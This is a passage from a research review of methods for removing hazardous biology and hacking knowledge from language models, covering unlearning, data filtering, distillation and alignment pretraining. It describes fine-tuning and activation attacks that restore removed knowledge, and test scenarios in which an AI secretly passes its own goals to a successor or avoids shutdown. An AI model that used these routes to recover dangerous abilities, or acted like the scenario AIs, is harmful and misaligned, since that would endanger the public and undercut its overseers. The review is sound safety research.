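| TAR, which trains against simulated tampering | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Circuit breaking withstood every prompt attack almost completely, but tampering removed nearly all of its effect. So it could be a useful safeguard for a company that keeps its weights private, but a poor one for an open-weight model. TAR resisted most of the fine-tuning, but the model could barely hold a conversation. A single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

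Some of these attacks used papers from the forget set, so they could have taught the model a little. But this probably doesn't explain much of the recovery, given its speed and the results with harmless text.

### Is the knowledge still there?

The main explanation for these failures is that unlearning leaves a representation in place but changes the model's access to it. Barez and colleagues describe a similar account of safety fine-tuning, in which the training adds a "wrapper" around abilities that the model keeps.

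The most direct evidence that unlearned models keep the knowledge comes from an attack that involved no training. Łucki and colleagues found the average difference between the activations of the original and unlearned models, then removed that component from the unlearned model's activations as it ran. The RMU model then scored 64.7 per cent, slightly above the original model. Its weights hadn't changed, so they must still have contained the answers.

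The failure of Li and colleagues' classifiers is weak evidence against this. They used the model's activations, which the method deliberately distorts, so they couldn't detect facts that remained in the weights. NPO is a better counterexample. Cancelling the corresponding component brought its score to only 45.1 per cent, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning. But NPO also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, by 6 points, so part of the effect may be general damage.

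A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't always reveal hidden knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned versions of four models with the same training budget. One version of Zephyr gained 17 points on the forgotten subject, but its general accuracy also rose, from 26 to 55 per cent, because unlearning had badly damaged the whole model and fine-tuning partly repaired it. The version of Zephyr unlearned with RMU gained 28 points from a score near chance, which is harder to explain as general repair.

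*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found another source of false recovery. The right answer was the longest option in 52 per cent of the cybersecurity questions on which an attack raised accuracy, compared with 14 per cent of the other questions. Some models had apparently relearned to pick the longest option, rather than the knowledge that had been removed.

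According to the same paper, existing methods fail because they mostly disrupt general representations that harmful and harmless knowledge share, and almost any fine-tuning can repair those representations. This would explain why training on harmless text is enough to bring the dangerous facts back. However, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) calls the fundamental mechanism poorly understood.

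Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that a model can retain knowledge its behaviour doesn't show, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained one small model on English and Korean text, and a second on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable, which is the best that any unlearning method that works on outputs could achieve.

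When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two copies behaved almost identically before this fine-tuning, so the difference must have come from what pretraining had left in the formerly bilingual model's weights. The experiment is close to the counterfactual test of seeding, and it had the same result with multiplication and division.

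### The stronger methods of 2025 and 2026

Newer methods are designed to make the changes harder to undo. CIR targets only representations specific to the unwanted facts, and its paper reports over 30 times the robustness of earlier methods with a thirtieth of the disruption. PISCES, which Barez and colleagues describe, uses a second network to find the components of the weights associated with a concept, then edits them directly. Both PISCES and the earlier method RMU bring accuracy on the targeted concept close to chance, so the informative test is whether the knowledge returns after retraining.

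Another approach is to find weights at which small changes have little effect on the model's outputs, so that a short fine-tuning run restores less of the removed knowledge. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), adding this to NPO matches TAR's robustness with far less computation. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on language and arithmetic, however, the approach lost much of its effect when the attacker trained for longer.

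*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents BECON, a method that also builds on NPO. After fine-tuning on 60 forgotten examples, a model treated with NPO alone fell to 0.37 on a measure of forgetting, while one treated with NPO and BECON stayed at 0.64. If the measure is one minus accuracy, which would fit the figures, the models answered 63 and 36 per cent of the questions correctly, respectively. This is a large improvement, but fine-tuning on 60 examples is a small attack.

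Making unlearning robust can also weaken a model's other abilities. *SAUL* (2026) tuned several methods until the resulting models all scored about 26 per cent on WMDP, then compared their scores on MMLU. A method designed to resist relearning left the model with 41 per cent, while SAUL's own method left it with 54.

Unlearning has improved since RMU, and the older failures don't show that removal is impossible. But testing with a fixed attack budget can make a defence look stronger than it is. Deeb and Roger fully reversed RepNoise, an earlier method designed to resist fine-tuning, after trying a wider range of training settings. The newer methods need testing against attacks of that kind, with far more than 60 examples, before anyone can rely on them for an open-weight model.

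### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

Lee and colleagues' third model suggests a better remedy. If old weights keep traces of what they have learned, a developer can make the model unlearn the knowledge and then train a different set of weights to copy its predictions, which is called *distillation*. The new model, or *student*, learns only from those predictions, so if they contain almost no Korean, it has little Korean to learn.

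In these experiments, student models that started from random weights relearned the forgotten subject much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning. Some were almost as slow as models that had never trained on it. The results also depended on the quality of the unlearning. RMU worked less well in arithmetic. After RMU, the original model correctly answered only 62 per cent of the problems it was still supposed to be able to solve, compared with 80 per cent after a better method.

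Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried resetting the old weights only partly. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from:

θ_student = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N

where N is random noise of the kind that normally initialises a network, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40 per cent of its old value and gains a little noise. Distillation then repairs the damage, usually until the student recovers 95 per cent of the unlearned model's performance on the subjects to be kept. A higher α gives more protection and requires more repair.

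At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as robust as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power that retraining would need. The developer had to label only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. This result is the best reply to premise 4, because it shows that a developer who discovers the danger only after pretraining can still get strong protection.

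However, removal takes computing on top of the original pretraining. If the original pretraining used as much computing as pretraining on filtered data would have, the developer uses 1.6 to 1.8 times as much in total as one who filtered at the start. Removal adds much less computing for developers who already planned to distil a large model into one that is cheaper to run, as many do.

UNDO also makes it hard to distinguish removing knowledge from training a new model. With α and β both at 1, the student starts from random weights and learns from broad, unlabelled text, which is pretraining except that the targets come from a teacher model. The student's weights never contained the dangerous knowledge, so none was removed from them. Lower values of α keep more of the old model, and in the language experiment robustness rose roughly in line with the amount of computation, with no clear point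 at which removal became retraining.

The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker than the evidence on Korean. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model from Google, with α at only 0.25. This made the WMDP knowledge harder to relearn across seven kinds of attack, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. They suspect that they distilled for too short a time, on text amounting to 0.015 per cent of the original pretraining corpus. Dangerous biology also overlaps with useful biology far more than Korean does with English, so a longer run might still remove some useful knowledge.

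## Keeping dangerous knowledge out during pretraining

Distilling an unlearned model into fresh weights works because the new weights never contained the dangerous knowledge. A developer can aim for the same result with *data filtering*, removing documents or tokens on a chosen subject before training. If premise 4 is right, a filtered model should withstand a much larger amount of hostile fine-tuning than an unlearned one, and lose little knowledge beyond the filtered subject.

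### Filtering biology out of a 6.9-billion-parameter model

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several language models from scratch on differently filtered versions of the same data. Their full filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist. The researchers had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, draw up the list from the 24,453 documents behind WMDP-Bio. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in without further review, and these make up about 92 per cent of the pretraining data.
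2. A classifier, itself a small language model, reads the rest and estimates how likely each document is to contain the unwanted knowledge. Documents above a threshold come out. The researchers trained the classifier on 198,184 labelled documents, including biology that experts had sorted into hazardous-looking material and ordinary science.

Running the classifier to filter the pretraining data took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train a model.

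Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. The *strong filter* removed everything the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This was 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of the mid-training documents. The *weak filter* did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in mid-training, and removed only 4.96 per cent of the documents there. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the mid-training documents that the blocklist had caught. The strong filter evidently removes a lot of harmless science, but the researchers saw no drop on general benchmarks outside biology.

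Before any attack, the filtered models scored near chance on the WMDP-Bio questions they had to answer without seeing the options. Circuit breaking, applied to the unfiltered model after pretraining, did slightly worse on these questions and slightly better on multiple choice. For a company whose users can only send prompts, filtering had no clear advantage over a good post-training safeguard.

The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers attacked the weights by fine-tuning. They trained each model on the WMDP-Bio papers for two passes, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this attack, which used over ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training safeguards could withstand. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text with no particular connection to biology. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models'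 scores did not change.

The Wikipedia result is better evidence that the knowledge was absent, because harmless text restored none of it, though it had restored most of what RMU had hidden.

One attack did work surprisingly well. The researchers searched for a change to the filtered models' activations that would make the models answer 32 sample questions correctly, and this change also raised their scores on other multiple-choice questions. The attack failed when the models couldn't see the answer options, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect it taught the models tricks for choosing among answers. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack.

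They also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false knowledge, by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP-Bio papers with errors and mixing the results into the mid-training data. This didn't improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. A virus paper with errors still uses the subject's vocabulary, which may help a model guess.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 305 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. An attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can easily run several thousand more, so their case for filtering depends on how hard it is to assemble a genuinely hazardous training set. They leave open how the effort spent collecting this data relates to how well fine-tuning on it works, which matters more to the value of filtering than the number of steps.

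### Filtered models can still use facts in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned in training if the fact is in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The questions were hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

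Filtering removed the facts but left the model able to read scientific text and apply it, so giving it a search tool may restore much of what the filter took out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for a passage could have read it without the model. That is a fair reply for a single fact but a weaker one for a long procedure, where the model may be useful for combining twenty passages and noticing which one doesn't fit.

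Circuit breaking partly closes this gap. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstracts, and anyone can do both to an open-weight model.

A company that keeps its weights private could make use of the same weakness. It could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

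### Filtering tokens instead of documents

The blocklist removes a whole document because of a few terms in it. Rathi and Radford tested a finer filter, in which a classifier labels every token and the developer removes only the medical ones. The simplest version changes the loss:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 if the classifier labels token t as medical and 1 if it doesn't. The model still reads the medical tokens as context for later words, but training never rewards it for predicting them. In a stricter version, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model can't read it either. The stricter version loses some of the sense of the surrounding text.

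Labelling individual tokens by hand would be very expensive, so Rathi and Radford produced the labels with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a network's activations into components that often correspond to recognisable subjects. They then used those labels to train a classifier that needs little compute.

The comparison of the two kinds of filter used models of 521 million parameters, pretrained with between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens removed. Whenever the two kinds weakened the models equally in medicine, token filtering weakened them less in biology.

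Their headline figures are for the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters. To measure how much filtering slowed the learning of medicine, they compared the computing power used to train each filtered model with what an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The unfiltered model would need about one-thirtieth as much as the model trained with document filtering, and less than one seven-thousandth as much as the model trained with token filtering.

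These factors are easier to picture as model sizes. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so training compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 then makes the 1.8-billion-parameter model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model √30 ≈ 5.5 times smaller, with some 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 makes it about as good as one 84 times smaller, with some 21 million. The smallest model in the experiments had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending a fitted line beyond the models they trained. There is good evidence that token filtering works much better than document filtering here, but not for the exact factor.

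Both slowdowns grew with model size. This is encouraging because they could plausibly have shrunk. Larger models learn more from each example, so a few documents that the filter missed might have been enough to teach them the dangerous material.

Tests of knowledge were consistent with the loss results. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical entrance and licensing exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. When they answered ordinary health questions in their own words, the token-filtered models gave correct answers about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford also found that token-filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, so a model apparently doesn't need to know medicine to recognise a question about it. The token-filtered models also generalised from refusal training better than the unfiltered model did.

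All filters make mistakes, and a document wrongly labelled harmless goes into training. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still work if the developer lowers its threshold so that it misses less harmful text. A lower threshold also removes more harmless text.

### Confining knowledge to part of the network

*Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the dangerous documents in the training data but limits which weights can learn from them. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject. When a labelled document comes up, training changes only the reserved weights:

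Δθ = −η · M(x) ⊙ ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient, the direction in which each weight must change to raise the loss on document x, and η is the step size. M(x) is a list of zeros and ones that switches the update on or off for each weight. After pretraining, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which should remove the knowledge. *Selective gradient masking* (Shilov et al., 2025) is a version of this idea.

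The method is attractive because it may tolerate labelling mistakes. If the reserved weights already predict virology well, they should also help to predict a virology document that the classifier missed, so the rest of the network should learn less from it. Rathi and Radford say the method should in principle be robust to such mistakes. They also point out that it resembles post-training safeguards because it depends on how the model organises its knowledge, whereas a filter works outside the model.

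### Training against the knowledge during pretraining

Filtering doesn't tell a model how to behave on the missing subject, and a model can still learn some medicine from biology pages that stay in the data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add a second safeguard. They use some of the removed documents to push the model in the opposite direction while pretraining is still going on:

1. A classifier ranks the pretraining documents by medical content. The highest-ranked ones, making up 20 per cent of all tokens, come out of the data.
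2. The model trains normally on what remains.
3. After every 50 ordinary steps, the program takes one step on documents from the top 5 per cent. This step is *gradient ascent*, which changes the weights to make the loss higher, and at the standard setting it uses five times the ordinary learning rate.

Gradient ascent on a finished model tends to damage everything else the model can do. During pretraining, 50 ordinary training steps follow each ascent step and repair most of the damage outside medicine.

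Training programs use running averages of recent gradients to steer each step. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for the ordinary steps and the ascent steps. When a model of 113 million parameters was trained with shared averages instead, its loss on medical text after pretraining was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 with separate averages. But nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of an attack, and the damage to the model's knowledge of biology was enormous. A model that seems ignorant before an attack can therefore still be easy to teach.

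To measure that, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed. They counted the tokens it took to bring each model's loss on other PubMed papers down to that of a model pretrained without a filter. The table gives these counts in millions.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
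| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone, and its advantage grew with each increase in size. General performance fell only slightly, though the model got somewhat worse at biology. The researchers used weaker ascent steps and a stricter token filter for the largest models, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

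Token filtering did only about twice as well as document filtering in the last row, a much smaller gap than the one between 7,000 and 30. The models, filters and measures all differ. One measure is how well models predict medical text after pretraining, and the other is how much more text a model needs to catch up. These can give different results because a model can start far behind and still catch up quickly.

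When suppression starts also matters. Glarou and Jaggi compared starting at the beginning of pretraining with starting 60 per cent of the way through, keeping the number of ascent steps the same. The late start gave more resistance at all three model sizes. At 224 million parameters, it required 6.8 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone, compared with 4.1 times for the early start. At 521 million, the gap narrowed to 16.0 times against 13.5, and the early start did less harm to biology and general knowledge. One explanation they offer is that a model early in pretraining hasn't yet separated its medical knowledge from the rest of its knowledge, so suppressing one damages the other. Larger models may reach that separation sooner.

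When the researchers continued the attack to 0.08 per cent of the pretraining tokens, or about 16 million, DETER still did better than document filtering on medical questions but only matched token filtering. Every method had lost its protection by the end of the attack. Nobody has yet tried combining DETER with token filtering. The experiments used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and only one pretraining run for each model.

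### Why 100,000 tokens and 300 million tokens can both be right

Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model returned to normal after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, which is less text than a long novel. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model resisted 305 million tokens. Both groups filtered whole documents, so something else must explain the roughly 3,000-fold difference.

The models were pretrained on very different amounts of data, so the budgets are easier to compare as shares of each model's pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi used about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 20.6 billion tokens for their largest model.

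| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | Pretraining tokens | Share | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtered | 305 million | 550 billion | 0.055% | Still resistant on questions |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtered | 0.10 million | 20.6 billion | 0.0005% | Matched the unfiltered model's text loss |
| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER | 2.09 million | 20.6 billion | 0.010% | Matched the unfiltered model's text loss |

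This reduces the gap between the two filtered models from about 3,000 to a little over 100. Even this adjustment probably overstates the effect of scale. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, pretraining grew ninefold from the smallest model to the largest, while the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million. If this trend continued up to 6.9 billion parameters, size would explain none of the gap.

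The measures explain more of it. Loss on PubMed text is an average over every word in a paper, and most of those words belong to the standard phrases, abbreviations and layout of medical writing rather than to facts. A model can learn these conventions from a few dozen papers.

Suppose a paper has 1,000 tokens, 10 of which state specific findings, and a filtered model's loss is higher than an unfiltered model's by 0.2 bits on each ordinary token and 6 bits on each of those 10. Its total loss on the paper is then 990 × 0.2 + 10 × 6 = 258 bits higher. If fine-tuning on similar papers brings its loss to 0.1 bits below the unfiltered model's on each ordinary token, but teaches it none of the findings, its total loss is 990 × 0.1 − 10 × 6 = 39 bits lower.

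The threshold makes this more likely. Glarou and Jaggi used their unfiltered model's loss on research papers as the threshold. That model had learned from educational web pages, so a model that had just trained on research papers could reach the threshold fairly easily. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens this took. O'Brien and colleagues set no threshold. They fixed the size of the attack and tested how well the model withstood it, using questions about particular facts.

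Glarou and Jaggi's results give some direct evidence that loss on medical text and performance on medical questions don't always recover together. After DETER's model regained the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text, it was still worse at medical questions than the model with document filtering alone, and it stayed worse for the rest of the attack.

The attacks also differed in quality. For each model, Glarou and Jaggi used the learning rate and schedule that reached the target with the fewest tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used one learning rate for the runs they report and acknowledge that a different attack might have extracted more.

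So the two experiments are compatible. Document filtering gives almost no protection against an attacker who wants a model that reads and writes medical text fluently, but considerable protection against one who wants it to recall particular facts, at least against attacks as strong as those tried so far.

### Biology models regain what filters removed

Models trained on protein or genome sequences provide the strongest evidence against filtering. Their developers usually release the weights, and AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some have cited filtered data as a reason this is safe.

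Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the pretraining data of ESM-2, a family of models that learn by filling in hidden letters in protein sequences. They pretrained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models were worse at filling in the letters of viral proteins, predicting the effects of mutations in them, and predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch, but they largely kept their performance on other proteins. The losses were mostly on viruses that infect humans, and they grew with the size of the model, as they did for medicine.

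Fine-tuning on sequences from the removed virus families then restored the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, but almost anyone could afford it even for the largest models, which took about 80 dollars' worth of time on an H100, a specialised AI chip.

O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks on the text models took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. They failed to undo the filter, while an attack that cost roughly the same succeeded on proteins, so the difference in outcome comes from what the models had to learn.

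ESM-2 is also a realistic target. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counts 1,196 biology models released since September 2024. Of these, 253 started from an existing model, most often one from the ESM-2 family. Fine-tuning ESM-2 on new proteins is therefore routine for many biologists, and an attacker could follow the same steps.

The evidence on genomes points in the same direction, though less decisively. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, fine-tuning on sequences from 110 harmful human-infecting viruses partially restored the abilities that the filter had reduced. GovAI concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers without stopping them, though until now such attacks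 have also taken time and skill.

*BioRiskEval*, a set of tests for biological foundation models, covers more kinds of harm. It measures how well a model predicts viral genomes, the effects of mutations and the virulence of a virus. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes the setting for these tests, in which an adversary fine-tunes an open-weight model to recover dangerous abilities. In some cases, fine-tuning quickly restored the excluded knowledge.

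BioRiskEval also uses *probing*, in which researchers leave the model unchanged and train a very simple predictor on its activations. Probing picked up signals about viruses in models whose developers had filtered viruses out of the training data. The predictor's own training on labelled examples contributes to this result, but the predictor can only combine what the activations already contain, so the model must have learned relevant features from the genomes of other organisms.

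These experiments show that filtering didn't make the predictive ability hard to regain. None of them shows that a restored model would help anyone make a dangerous virus. A model that predicts viral proteins well may still be unable to design one that works, and a laboratory would still have to build it.

### Facts and shared patterns

One explanation for these results is that a filter removes isolated facts much more thoroughly than it removes patterns the dangerous subject shares with harmless subjects.

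Viral proteins are made of the same amino acids as other proteins and fold by the same physics. A model trained on proteins from bacteria, plants and animals has therefore learned most of what it needs to predict viral ones, and has left to learn only how they differ from the rest. Proteins in the same family also resemble each other, so each sequence in the fine-tuning data helps the model predict the rest of its family.

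Many of the facts in a laboratory protocol are of little help in guessing the others. Knowing the right temperature for one step, for example, tells a model little about the concentration needed in another. Deeb and Roger relied on the same property when they chose their facts. A model that lacks 1,000 such facts has to learn each one from the fine-tuning data, and O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on each paper only twice in their attack.

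This account also fits the medical experiments, in which the models quickly relearned the general patterns of medical writing but were slower to recover their ability to answer questions. It would explain why filtering helps keep out the kind of knowledge described earlier as precise, and it suggests that filtering stops protecting when a dangerous task depends on general competence.

The text and protein experiments also used different tests, model sizes and amounts of pretraining, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences. A researcher could check the explanation by removing two groups of viruses from a protein model's pretraining data and then fine-tuning the model on one group. If performance on the other group also recovered, the model would be relying on patterns the groups share. Otherwise, each group would have to be taught separately, as facts are.

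Outside the laboratory, differences in the available data make the contrast sharper. GovAI points out that anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on public genetic sequences. People compile genetic databases for good reasons, but an attacker can use them without special expertise. A usable collection of text that teaches weapons work may not exist, and until one does, the attack is harder than its computing cost suggests.

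### Hacking and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is a composite skill that draws on ordinary programming knowledge, so on this account filtering should do much less against it. The best evidence comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in October 2026. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training and published a comparison with a version trained with that material included.

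The comparison used Moonshot's own test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version trained with the security material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, while the released model solved 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent. Further training raised the score by 57.2 points with the security material and by 47.7 points without it, so five-sixths of the improvement came from something other than that material.

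When the score fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, the share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The drop looks smaller because the first score was so close to the maximum. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, which also narrows the gap. If all tasks were equally hard, the success rate for a single attempt would have fallen from about 54 to 43 per cent. This is still a modest reduction, and the released model remains far more capable than its predecessor.

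Moonshot changed later stages of Kimi's training, so Kimi doesn't test filtering during pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, with much more computing power spent on post-training. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) says that the company removed data from "the training corpus" and from its reinforcement learning environments, which could suggest that it filtered all of its training data. According to Maier's more specific account, Moonshot traced the growth in hacking ability to security-related content in its mid-training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, and removed material from both stages.

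The main pretraining run was therefore unfiltered, and whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security from it remained in the weights. Removing the same material from the start might have lowered the score by more than 9.5 points. Or it might have made little difference, because Moonshot deliberately kept the general coding tasks, and learning to write working programs involves learning how programs fail. A large model pretrained without security material could settle this, but nobody has published one.

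Maier is only partly right to conclude that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose and that the ability came with broad coding data, since the original reinforcement learning mix included security tasks. The released model is better evidence for this conclusion because it reached 81 per cent after Moonshot had removed those tasks. This supports premise 1 for hacking more directly than Mythos Preview did, because Moonshot compared two versions of the same model.

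Moonshot justified releasing Kimi by comparing it with other models. It aimed not to extend what freely available models can do, and by its own measurement DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored higher than Kimi, at 85.7 per cent. Without the cuts, Kimi would have scored higher than V4.1-Flash.

Moonshot's comparison does not cover tamper resistance. The company has since published the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can train the model on security tasks and measure how quickly it closes the 9.5-point gap. A model that already solves four-fifths of the tasks can be trained on its own successful solutions, which a program can check.

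## Whether dispositions learned in pretraining survive later training

Moonshot could identify the documents and tasks that taught hacking most directly. Deceitfulness is harder to trace to a source, because novels, court reports and history books are full of people who lie. But a developer who cares about how a model behaves as an AI assistant can start with the narrower body of text that describes how AI systems behave.

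### Changing the training text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about misbehaving AI makes a model misbehave. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first used ordinary web text. For the second, a blocklist removed most documents about AI, including fiction about hostile robots. The removed documents made up 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. The third and fourth used the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the tokens. In the third model's synthetic documents, an AI system chooses a *misaligned* action, one that goes against what its developers or users want, while in the fourth's it chooses the aligned action.

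The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or, secretly, its own. The misaligned action always offers some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. For each of 2,671 scenarios, the researchers generated thousands of synthetic documents about similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook.

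All four models then received the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. In the last column, the prompt included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Base model | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
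| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The aligned examples had a large effect, and most of it survived post-training. The fourth model was 36 points better than the unfiltered one before post-training and 25 points better afterwards. Because both models had the same post-training, this is good evidence that a tendency learned in pretraining can survive it.

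However, the safety data used in post-training mostly taught models to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, while the test measures deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why post-training didn't improve the fourth model at all. They also tested OLMo 2 7B, an open model trained without these synthetic documents, and it chose the misaligned action only 8 per cent of the time with the same prompt. The two models differ in many ways, but a developer can evidently get a score this low without changing the pretraining data about AI.

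### Why misaligned examples led to a better-aligned model

The third model's results count against the idea that models simply adopt the conduct they have seen attributed to AI. Before post-training, the misaligned examples made it slightly more likely to choose the misaligned action. After post-training, it chose that action 21 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. It also did better than the unfiltered model on the textbook questions and with every other system prompt the researchers tried.

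Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour early in training make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as other researchers had found with toxic text. Two further models received misaligned examples only during mid-training or just after it, and as base models they chose the misaligned action 67 and 74 per cent of the time. Post-training reduced this to 42 and 43 per cent, still above the unfiltered model's rate. But it lowered the rate by 25 to 31 points in all three models given misaligned examples, compared with 11 points in the unfiltered model. This gives the suggestion some support, though a model that starts with a higher rate also has more room to improve.

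This doesn't explain why the model with misaligned examples throughout pretraining started so much lower than the other two, even though it had seen about ten times as many of them. Its rate fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, while the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues found no obvious fault in their set-up to explain this. The models practised multiple-choice questions during mid-training, so the fall may partly reflect the format of the test. Chance may also have contributed, because the researchers had the resources for only one pretraining run per condition.

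### What a two-option test says about conduct

A model that picked answers at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The unfiltered base model chose it 45 per cent of the time and the one trained with misaligned examples 51 per cent, so their scores may reflect random guessing as much as any harmful tendency. Scores of 9 or 74 per cent are more informative because guessing wouldn't produce them.

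Even these scores mainly measure which answer a model associates with the character it has been told to play. Tice and colleagues checked their questions on GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. It chose the misaligned action less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99 per cent of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. The questions are therefore clear, but changing the instruction reversed the model's answers without any change to its weights.

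The aligned examples may also have taught the models how to answer this particular type of question. When the researchers instead used public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, the results were much worse. The aligned examples had little effect on a standard test of the Big Five personality traits, which suggests that they didn't change the models' character very broadly.

Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a misaligned model that Anthropic researchers put through standard safety training. It then behaved safely in chat-like conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* were too small to test as agents, so it's unknown whether the ones that gave better answers would also have acted better.

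### Do models revert to their pretraining?

Some researchers think post-training is fragile because further training tends to return a model to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency *elasticity* and compares it to a stretched spring.

The argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. Storing a token takes as many bits as the model's loss on it, so reducing the loss makes the compressed text shorter. Suppose pretraining used 550 billion tokens and fine-tuning used 4 billion, roughly as in *Alignment Pretraining*. Reducing the loss on the pretraining data by 0.01 bits per token would save 5.5 billion bits. To save as much on the fine-tuning data, the model would have to reduce its loss there by about 1.4 bits per token. A model too small to fit all the data therefore compresses it best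 by fitting the larger dataset more closely than the smaller one.

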